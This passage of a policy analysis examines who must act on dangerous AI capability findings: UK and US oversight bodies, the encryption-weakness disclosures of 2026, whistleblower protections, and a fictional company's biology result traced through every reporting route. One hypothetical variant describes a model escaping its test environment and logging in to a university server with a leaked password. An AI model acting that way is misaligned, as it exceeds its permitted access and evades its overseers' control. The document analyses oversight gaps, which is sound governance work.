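### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so Anthropic was free to withhold its latest one in September 2026. If the institute finds a dangerous capability, it can tell the developer and warn ministers. Britain has no AI law for frontier models that would let the institute or ministers order the developer to delay the release.

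The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, found that voluntary cooperation cannot ensure that the institute sees new models in time, that companies reveal their incidents, or that anyone acts when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The last gap is the most relevant to a capability finding. At present, when the institute considers a model dangerous and its developer doesn't, the developer's view prevails.

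The committee identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each. The gaps include a lack of statutory powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants evidence of safety before release, controls on training and internal use, and independent checks of developers' safety claims. It believes a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

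A British power to stop a model would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the strongest models outside the UK's jurisdiction. Ministers could keep a model from British customers, but they could not stop its training in San Francisco or keep out a model with published weights. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer might simply delay its British launch. The right to examine a model before release could be more valuable, because the institute's staff are good at testing and could share a serious result with allies.

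Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in a letter dated September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticised a system in which many regulators deal with AI but "no single body co-ordinates" them.

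The British government has so far put international agreement first. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). On November 30, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

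This order has some merit, given where the developers are based. But a G20 agreement could take years, and in the meantime the UK could require companies to give the institute access to models sold in Britain.

By convention, the government responds to a parliamentary committee's report within two months, so *Guardrails for growth* should get a response by about January 18, 2027. No similar convention would apply if UK AISI told ministers that a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

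### The recipients compared

| Recipient | What it may demand | What it may order | What it must do on receiving a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to models | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall, through the Commission | No duty to respond |
| Cal OES | Only the reports that SB 53 already requires | Nothing | Review developers' incident reports; no clear duty to assess internal-use summaries |
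| California attorney general | Evidence, through investigative subpoenas | Nothing directly; can sue for penalties | No duty to respond |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by law | Nothing by law | No published duty |
| FTC | Documents and testimony in its investigations | An end to unfair or deceptive practices, subject to the courts | No duty to respond |
| CAISSI | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Nothing | No published duty |
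| UK AISI | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Nothing | No statutory duty |

### The weaknesses in internet encryption

At the end of 2026, a capability finding tested the American arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption while testing unreleased models. Much of the encryption that protects banking, email and web browsing relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, and someone who found a shortcut might be able to read private messages or impersonate a trusted website.

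The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards are newer encryption methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The incident reporting laws would not have applied, because nobody had attacked anything. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the NSA and CAISSI anyway, and that private conversations with the administration had been going on since the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this because the companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries.

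The administration asked the companies to pause this line of research. On December 2, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It told them to find and remove several older methods. The NSA has formal authority over the security of those networks, but no comparable published authority over a private company's research.

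Accounts of the pause differ. The joint statement describes restricted access to the findings, tighter security around the most capable models, and new safeguards to keep models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption, but it doesn't mention a pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. The next day, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two unnamed sources who said all three had complied. One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google halted its work in November.

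The pause probably happened, since the sources' account is specific and the companies' statement doesn't contradict it. Oddly, the public has to work this out from anonymous sources. Unlike an official order, a private request has no text, legal basis or end date, and a company can't challenge it in court. Yet a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find a request almost as hard to refuse.

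The NSA now wants more lasting controls. According to the sources, it has shared proposals with the companies that would require security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, limit customers' ability to use commercial models to search for weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A first look would make clear who receives this kind of finding, but the reported proposals do not specify what the NSA would then have to do.

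The NSA both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so it may have a use for a weakness that it also needs to defend against. The US government has a procedure for a similar conflict over software flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh keeping a flaw secret against getting it fixed. Its 2017 charter normally gives agencies five business days to say whether they have an interest in a flaw, a rare example of a deadline for officials who receive a finding. It is unclear whether the process covers a mathematical weakness that a company reports in confidence. Even if it does, Soghoian (2026) doubts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that it balances secrecy and safety fairly.

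Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, also criticises how little the agencies told the people who have to fix the problem. In a short statement on December 3, NIST (2026), which sets the civilian encryption standards, expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to move to them faster, and promised to re-examine how long the older methods would remain adequate. It did not name an affected algorithm. Without official detail, people relied on posts by executives and cryptographers, some of whom suspected that the problem affected the elliptic-curve methods used across much of the internet. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

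It was reasonable for the agencies to say little, because naming the weak method tells attackers where to look. But a hospital with twenty old systems needs to know which to upgrade first. NIST could at least have ranked the older methods by urgency without describing their weaknesses.

The pause itself is harder to judge. The administration feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway, and one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A short pause while the agencies secured the findings and prepared a warning seems reasonable, but an open-ended one would mostly hold back the researchers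 who had reported them.

The process worked fairly well for one without any legal duties. The companies reported their findings, the agencies understood them, and a public warning followed sooner than the companies had expected. But encryption is the NSA's own field, and the agency had strong reasons of its own to respond. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. Sam Altman said on a podcast that encryption was something of a special case because the government was so interested in it.

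A biology finding might not get the same attention. The federal government has biodefence laboratories and many capable scientists, but no published rule makes any of them responsible for handling a dangerous result from an AI company. If a developer sent such a result to CAISI, the centre's staff could recognise how serious it was, but they would then have to find another agency willing to deal with it.

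## Whistleblower channels and who must answer them

When executives ignore a capability finding or decide not to disclose it outside the company, an employee may be the only person left who can report it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for reporting, but few require whoever receives the report to do anything about it. An employee can therefore have full legal protection and still get no answer.

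### Who can report in California

In California, any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency. If a danger involves no suspected violation, only a "covered employee" can safely report it. The labour code, as published by FindLaw, defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

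The people who run dangerous capability evaluations should qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections, but a product manager who sees the scores in a meeting might not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the law's definition of who is protected could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible.

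To be protected, a covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected.

The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include Cal OES, the agency that receives the companies' own risk summaries, or journalists, outside evaluators or foreign bodies such as UK AISI.

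An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps employees a good deal, because employers rarely admit to retaliating. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which would not deter one with over $500 million in revenue.

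The attorney general's duties are much lighter. The office must refer whistleblower hotline calls to a suitable authority for review and possible investigation, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for it to intervene if nobody has broken the law. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the office is hiring an AI expert, who should be able to understand a biology result.

### Findings that break no law

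Most capability findings involve no violation of law, so whether a covered employee can report one in California depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must cause more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the model must contribute to that harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

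A biology finding is the most likely to qualify. If a model could guide novices through making a pathogen and executives planned to release it with weak filters, a member of the evaluation team would have a strong case. The case would be weaker if the company kept the model under tight security while it built better safeguards, because the danger has to come from what the company is doing.

LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the definition, however large it is. Astra's ability to plan and carry out attacks from a high-level goal might therefore count, while a model that made a criminal gang far more effective might not. Automated AI research isn't on the list, so an employee alarmed that Anthropic had met its automated-research threshold would have to connect that to one of the listed dangers, such as a model escaping control.

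The employee may be safer looking for a violation to report, such as a misleading statement about the risk. If a large developer skipped a test that its safety framework promised, any employee could report it without estimating how many people the model might kill. But this protection depends on what the company has promised, and staff will find it hard to identify a breach if the framework is vague.

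### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires a large developer to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses, according to FindLaw.

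This gives a board a source of information besides the managers who want to launch a model, but it may still be too slow. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using an early version. Someone who had reported a concern on the first day might have received a single update by then, and the directors might not have heard about the concern. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the directors to decide anything after reading the report.

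Another weakness, according to LawAI, is that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation under the same section. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that section if the company identified and punished them.

### Europe's deadlines

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets firmer deadlines. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give the reporter feedback within three months. National authorities must do the same, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. The feedback must explain what the recipient has done or plans to do, and why. If a worker reports to an authority and sees no appropriate action by the deadline, the worker can go public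 and still be protected by the directive.

Three months is twice as long as the six weeks at Anthropic, but a recipient who must give reasons can't file the report away and ignore it. The threat of publicity also gives the recipient a motive to answer.

The directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The AI Office had opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not yet protect them when they reported breaches of the AI Act.

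The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where people can follow the progress of their report and answer officials' questions without giving their names. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies, but they probably cannot insist on an answer within three months, because the directive's deadlines apply to companies and national authorities, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Commission also takes complaints from the wider public, but its *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves.

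A capability finding qualifies for whistleblower protection more easily in Europe than in California, at least if it concerns a model that the AI Act covers. The Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a dangerous result could itself be a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. But a researcher in San Francisco fired by an American employer would probably have to rely on American law.

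### Federal law in the United States

No federal law specifically protects AI company staff who report a dangerous model. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a superior at work.

The bill's definition of an "AI violation" suits capability findings unusually well because it includes "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could report a company's failure to deal with such a danger without having to identify a broken rule or meet a 50-casualty threshold.

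Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use arbitration clauses to keep these cases out of court. The 180-day limit applies only to the retaliation complaint, and the bill sets no deadline for anyone to deal with the dangerous model.

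The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and WTFVote's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed no later action in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch considered this the whistleblower bill's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December.

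Existing securities law helps only if a finding bears on what a company has told investors. Staff can report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC's rules bar anyone, including private companies, from using a confidentiality agreement to stop them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects workers at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If executives assured investors that a model was safe while hiding results that suggested otherwise, an employee could report that. A company that told investors nothing false about a dangerous model might not have broken any securities law. The SEC also doesn't have to tell whistleblowers what it did with their tips.

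Federal employees have a stronger route under the Whistleblower Protection Act. They can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, which has 45 days to decide whether the report is substantially likely to be right. If so, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and normally has 60 days to report back. A scientist at NIST's AI testing centre who believed the government was ignoring a biology result could therefore start a process with deadlines for both the Office and the agency head, although the AI company researcher who first obtained the result could not.

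### Britain

British law sets a lower threshold than California's for the safety concerns AI workers can report. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, if the report is in the public interest. Danger to one person is enough, even if no one has broken the law. An employer cannot use a contract to prevent such a report. This matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

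The worker can go to the employer or to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list. Britain has no regulator for frontier models. Unless ministers add UK AISI to the list, a worker who reports a finding to it must meet stricter conditions. Prescribed persons must publish a yearly summary of the reports they receive and what they did about them, but they don't have to investigate each one. The Commons business committee found in November that voluntary cooperation cannot ensure that companies reveal their incidents, which makes reports from insiders more valuable.

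| Recipient | Can a worker report a danger that breaks no law? | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Covered employees only | Refer hotline calls to a suitable authority |
| Large developers in California | Covered employees only | Update the reporter monthly and directors quarterly |
| EU companies and national authorities | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Acknowledge within seven days; give feedback within three months, or six for authorities in justified cases |
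| EU AI Office | Same as above | Follow its own procedures; no clear deadline |
| SEC | No | No duty to report back |
| US Office of Special Counsel | Federal employees only | Decide within 45 days whether to require an investigation |
| UK prescribed persons | Yes, if it endangers health or safety | Publish a yearly summary |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of the current interest in AI whistleblowers began with a 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

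In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did little for them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism and to set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee.

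Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. Grassley wrote to the company that the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected reports. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. SB 53 has since barred frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. These are gains, but a former employee with shares in a private company may still hesitate to upset the company.

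### Company channels

AIWI supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. When its *Call on AI companies* began a campaign for more openness, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies it tracked that had already published its whistleblowing policy.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lets staff report anonymously through a hotline that has been open since April 2024, and confirms that they can go to government agencies. It has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. OpenAI has revised the policy since first publishing it.

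Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through an outside provider, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer is also one of the two people who judge Anthropic's Risk Reports, so a complaint that the company misjudged a finding could go to someone who made the judgement. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy partly addressed this problem by calling for a way to take reports about the officer's conduct to a board member, and for regular updates to the board on substantial breaches. The channel also covers only suspected breaches, so it doesn't cover an employee's concern that Anthropic made a dangerous decision while following its policy.

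Google DeepMind's staff can use the general channels in Google's public code of conduct, which include managers, human resources and the compliance team. The code covers subjects from bribery to harassment, so it is less helpful for finding out which executive will read a virology result. For all three companies, California's quarterly rule is the strongest assurance that covered employees' reports will reach directors.

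Employees may not trust any of these channels. AIWI has evidence that many AI staff don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, although a group that helps whistleblowers probably hears mostly from unhappy staff. AIWI also cites research showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure is less alarming given that most people raise a concern at work before going anywhere else.

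A dispute in October 2026 is unlikely to have increased trust. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers deny this and say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

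These details come from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two other critics of the company. It takes the researchers' side. OpenAI had not published its evidence by then, so outsiders could not tell who was right. Either way, the case exposes a gap in SB 53, because the law's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators whom an employee might tell about a grave danger.

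### Contractors, evaluators and people bound by secrecy

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees, but developers often hire contractors to attack their models and test for dangerous capabilities. LawAI thinks some long-term contractors who work full-time for one company could argue in court that they are employees. New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it includes contractors and covers dangers to public health and safety.

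California law protects staff of outside evaluators from retaliation by their own employer if they report a violation, but SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access because one of its staff spoke to the government. A confidentiality agreement adds to the risk. Federal trade secret law protects people who confidentially tell an official about a suspected violation of the law, but a dangerous test result may not involve a violation.

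The federal bill might not help outside evaluators either. It covers contractors but defines an employer as someone who pays them for their work. To stay independent, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so the bill might not protect its staff against OpenAI. Some evaluators can at least use Anthropic's internal channel, which appears to be open to its research partners and evaluation organisations, according to AIWI's analysis.

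People who handle classified information have fewer channels for reporting a finding. An American official can report it to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, but giving it to a newspaper could be a crime. In Britain, a report loses its protection if making it is an offence, for example under the Official Secrets Act. The EU directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place. Governments are more likely to classify findings that are more dangerous, which limits whom the discoverer can tell.

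### Leaks of hazardous information

Companies have good reason to worry about what whistleblowers disclose. A full report on a biology result might include steps for making a pathogen, and a report on hacking might describe flaws that nobody has fixed, so a careless leak could cause the harm the employee was trying to prevent. Either report could also reveal trade secrets.

The usual approach is to protect reports to people who can handle the information securely, and to keep dangerous details out of the first message. An employee can tell an official which model is involved, which threshold it may have crossed and who decided to ignore the result, without attaching the protocol. The official can then arrange to see the rest safely. The signatories of the 2024 letter largely accepted this approach. They agreed to use confidential channels first once adequate ones existed, but wanted to be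 free to speak publicly until then.

This is a sensible compromise if whoever receives the report replies. An employee who hears nothing for two months while the company prepares a release will find it much harder to keep a dangerous result confidential.

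## One finding followed through every route

Northmere is a fictional AI company and the events below are invented, but the rules that apply to it are real. It is based in San Francisco, had $2 billion in revenue last year and trained its newest model with more than 10^26 operations. It sells other models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. About 400 of its staff use the new model for research experiments. No product depends on it, and Northmere does not plan to release it for six months.

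On Monday, December 7, 2026, Northmere's biology team gets the result of a test in which novices try to plan the production of a known pathogen. Seven out of 20 succeed with the model's help, and two out of 20 succeed without it. The model has not harmed anyone, and the groups are so small that the gap could be chance. But the team cannot rule out that the model has crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons.

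Northmere copied its safety framework from OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which is unusually detailed about who decides what, although OpenAI is now rewriting it.

### The first week

The biology team writes up the result for the company's Safety Advisory Group. Someone may first need to decide whether the framework covers the model. OpenAI's framework covers an agent used only inside the company if the agent substantially advances the capability frontier, and the advisory group decides unclear cases. On Tuesday, Northmere's group decides that the framework applies.

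When the group meets on Thursday, it can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more research. With only 20 people in each arm of the trial, more research is the natural choice, and the biology team thinks a larger trial will take three months. The framework sets no deadline for the research, and staff can use the model in the meantime. The company can ask the group to fast-track an urgent risk but is not required to.

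A firm answer on Thursday might have changed little. In OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level for biology needs strong security during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. A model at the High level for hacking also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A biology result would halt development only at the Critical level, for example if the model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen. So even if the group had declared the High threshold crossed, Northmere's 400 staff could have kept using the model as long as its security was good enough.

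The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can stop the model's use at any time. The advisory group cannot prevent a decision by withholding its advice. If Northmere had copied Anthropic's policy instead, it would not have had to publish an analysis of the model, because the only concern is biology.

### The second and third weeks

Nobody has to tell Northmere's directors about the result. Under OpenAI's framework, the board's safety committee can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. The directors could stop staff from using the model, but only if they knew there was something to ask about. So far, management has only agreed to a larger trial, which would look sensible in any briefing. Anthropic's trust might hear sooner, because Anthropic promises it regular briefings that cover capability evaluations, although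 the policy does not define "regular".

Northmere also hosts an outside team that studies whether its models deceive people. The team's assignment doesn't cover biology, so the company doesn't have to share the result with it. The evaluators might still hear about the result informally from an employee, but limits on their contact with staff could make that difficult. NPR reports that Apollo Research's staff at OpenAI must involve the company before they have a substantive discussion with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four outside groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. If Northmere's evaluators did learn of the result, they could urge the company to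 act, but they could not stop the model's use.

A member of the biology team could report the result to California's attorney general but might not have whistleblower protection, because it is hard to argue that Northmere's activities pose a substantial danger while the company is running a larger trial and has no release planned. The attorney general also could not order Northmere to do anything about the model. The company's anonymous channel might work better, because the report would reach the directors within about three months.

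### The tenth week and after

Northmere sent its last summary of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in mid-November, so the next is due in mid-February. The company's lawyers have two defensible reasons to leave out the biology result. First, the larger trial is still running, so there is no finished assessment to summarise. Second, the main danger would come from outside users after the model's release, not from Northmere's own staff.

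If the lawyers include the result, a few people at Cal OES can read it. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* calls Cal OES "an important governing body for frontier AI", but the agency has no clear duty to assess the summary and no power to stop the model's use. It also may not be able to get help from federal specialists, because the clause that lets it pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports does not mention the summaries of internal risks.

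The EU's AI Office knows that the model exists, because Northmere had to notify the European Commission about its computing power. Northmere does not have to send the office the test result until the release in June. Until then, it can decide in private that the risk is acceptable. Even if officials heard about the result early, they probably could not stop staff in San Francisco from using the model. Following the Code does not guarantee safety either. METR (2025) wrote a template framework based mainly on the Code and said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

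No federal law requires Northmere to report the result to anyone in Washington. If it has a testing agreement with CAISSI, it could send the result there on the first Monday. The centre's specialists would understand it, but would have no published duty to respond and no power to halt the model's use. Nobody yet knows whether the Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system will cover a result like this one.

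By mid-February, Northmere's staff have used the model for ten more weeks. Its managers may never have decided whether the model crossed the threshold, and nobody has broken a rule.

### Changing one fact at a time

**Management disputes the result.** Northmere's managers say the novices could have found the same plan in published papers. They may be right. If so, California's law gives them another reason to leave the result out of their summary, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Managers also have a financial reason to doubt the test, because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

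The advisory group could still recommend treating the model as High, but Northmere's leaders appoint its members and can reject their advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as past a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they were, but this statement does not commit OpenAI to doing so again. Once Northmere's leaders reject the result, the company's internal process ends, and the finding goes further only if an employee reports it or a director asks about it.

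**An outside evaluator finds it first.** Northmere shares the model with a biosecurity organisation, which runs the test and gets the same result. This does not trigger California's transparency report, because SB 53 does not count sharing a model for evaluation as deployment. If the organisation has terms like those Transluce has with OpenAI, it can take its full results to the board's safety committee that week, though the committee would not have to reply. That is a large improvement on an ordinary testing contract, under which the evaluator would report to Northmere in private and the result might never reach the directors or anyone outside the company.

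**The model also acts outside its test environment.** During a follow-up test on Wednesday, the model gets onto the internet and logs in to a university's server with a leaked password. It does not copy or break anything. Under the EU's Code, Northmere may now have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, although the company could argue that the law does not cover unreleased models. The login also counts as a control incident under the voluntary federal practices. California's rules probably would not apply, because nobody was hurt.

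The university may have its own record of the login and could start asking about it. But any reports would be about the login, and it isn't clear that Northmere would have to mention the biology test in them. An official who learned that the model had escaped might well ask what else it could do, and that could be the most likely way for a government to learn of the biology result before June.

**Release is due next week.** Northmere needs sufficient safeguards before it can release a High model, and a safety committee like OpenAI's could halt the launch. California's public report and the EU's Model Report are both due by the day of release, although Northmere could send an interim version of the EU report first and the full results in January.

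A three-month trial cannot finish in a week, so the chief executive has to either postpone the launch or treat the model as High and rely on the safeguards already in place. The second choice could be responsible if those safeguards are good. But the company would be making it with customers waiting, after months when it could have studied the model without that pressure.

If Northmere had only $200 million in revenue, it would be exempt from most of California's duties, including the safety framework, the anonymous channel and the summary of internal risks. It would still have to report incidents, and the EU's duties would still apply because they depend on computing power.

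A specialised biology model trained with less than 10^25 operations would also escape most of these rules, unless the European Commission specifically designated it. The California Legislature acknowledged in the opening section of SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that another law might then be needed. Until it passes one, a test result at a small developer with no safety framework could go no further than the scientist who ran the test.

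### The routes compared

The table uses the original case again, in which Northmere itself found the result, the model stayed inside its test environment, and the release was six months away.

| Route | Who receives the result? | What must they do? | By when? | Can they stop staff from using the model? | What follows if they do nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive | Review it and choose a next step, which can be more research | No deadline | The chief executive can | Staff keep using the model |
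| Board | Directors, if management tells them | Nothing specific to this result | No deadline | Yes | Management's decision stands |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, if Northmere shares it | Nothing, as biology is outside its assignment | No deadline | No | Nothing |
| Employee's report | California attorney general | Refer a hotline call to a suitable authority | No deadline | No | No automatic next step |
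| California summary | Cal OES, if Northmere includes the result | No clear duty to assess it | Summary due in ten weeks; no deadline for a response | No | Nothing |
| EU | AI Office, at release | No duty to respond | Report due in six months; no deadline for a response | Probably not in the United States | Nothing |
| US federal government | CAISSI, if Northmere volunteers it | No published duty | No deadline | No legal power to | Nothing |

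### Where the finding stops

The list below ranks six stall points by how many of the seven routes they affect. A stall point affects a route if it can stop or delay the finding there without anyone breaking a rule. The ranking is crude because it counts all routes equally, although the company's own process matters more than the others while a model is still inside the company.

1. Nobody has to declare the threshold crossed by a certain date. This affects all seven routes. The advisory group can keep asking for research, and no director, evaluator or official has to settle the question for it. The evidence is mostly the absence of deadlines in the rules, so this is largely an inference. One real case fits it: Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, which METR thought it might have crossed by mid-July.

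2. Nobody outside the company can order its staff to stop using the model. This affects five routes: the outside evaluator, the employee's report, California, the EU and the federal government. It is an inference from the powers in the published rules, and the least certain part is how far the EU's powers reach. VandeHei's report that American officials have quietly held back several models suggests that informal pressure can sometimes do what those rules cannot.

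3. The executives who receive the result also own the launch, and they largely control who else hears about it. This also affects five routes: the company's own process, the board, the outside evaluator, California and the federal government. It is well documented. OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the company's leadership, and in 2022 its directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India only because an employee mentioned it.

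4. The urgent reporting rules apply only after harm or some other event. This affects three routes: California, the EU and the federal government. The definitions are explicit, and there is a real case for California. Officials there said that even the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, as GovAI notes.

5. No agency has to pass the result on. This affects two routes, California and the federal government. It is an inference from the texts. Davis Wright Tremaine describes California's power to share incident reports as an authorisation, not a duty, and no published rule tells CAISSI where to send a biology result. The summaries sent to Cal OES are confidential, so the public would be unlikely to learn if one had stopped there.

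6. The evaluator may not be free to speak. This affects only one route but is among the best documented. Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's unreleased models, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a public report. It would matter much more if the evaluator had found the result first, because nobody else outside the company would know about it.

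## Rules that would oblige a named person to act

In nuclear supply, hospital laboratories and securities law, American rules oblige particular people to respond to worrying results, often before anyone knows whether there is a serious problem. No American rule does this for findings of dangerous AI capabilities, although researchers have proposed several that would partly do so.

### Defective parts in nuclear plants

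The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), usually called Part 21, applies to companies that build or run nuclear facilities or supply their safety-related parts. It also applies personally to those companies' directors and "responsible officers", the executives with authority over the work. If a manufacturer discovers that a valve it sold to a nuclear plant doesn't match the contract specification, for example, it has to find out whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard.

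| What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company evaluates the fault | 60 days after discovery |
| If it can't finish, it sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report saying when it will | The same 60 days |
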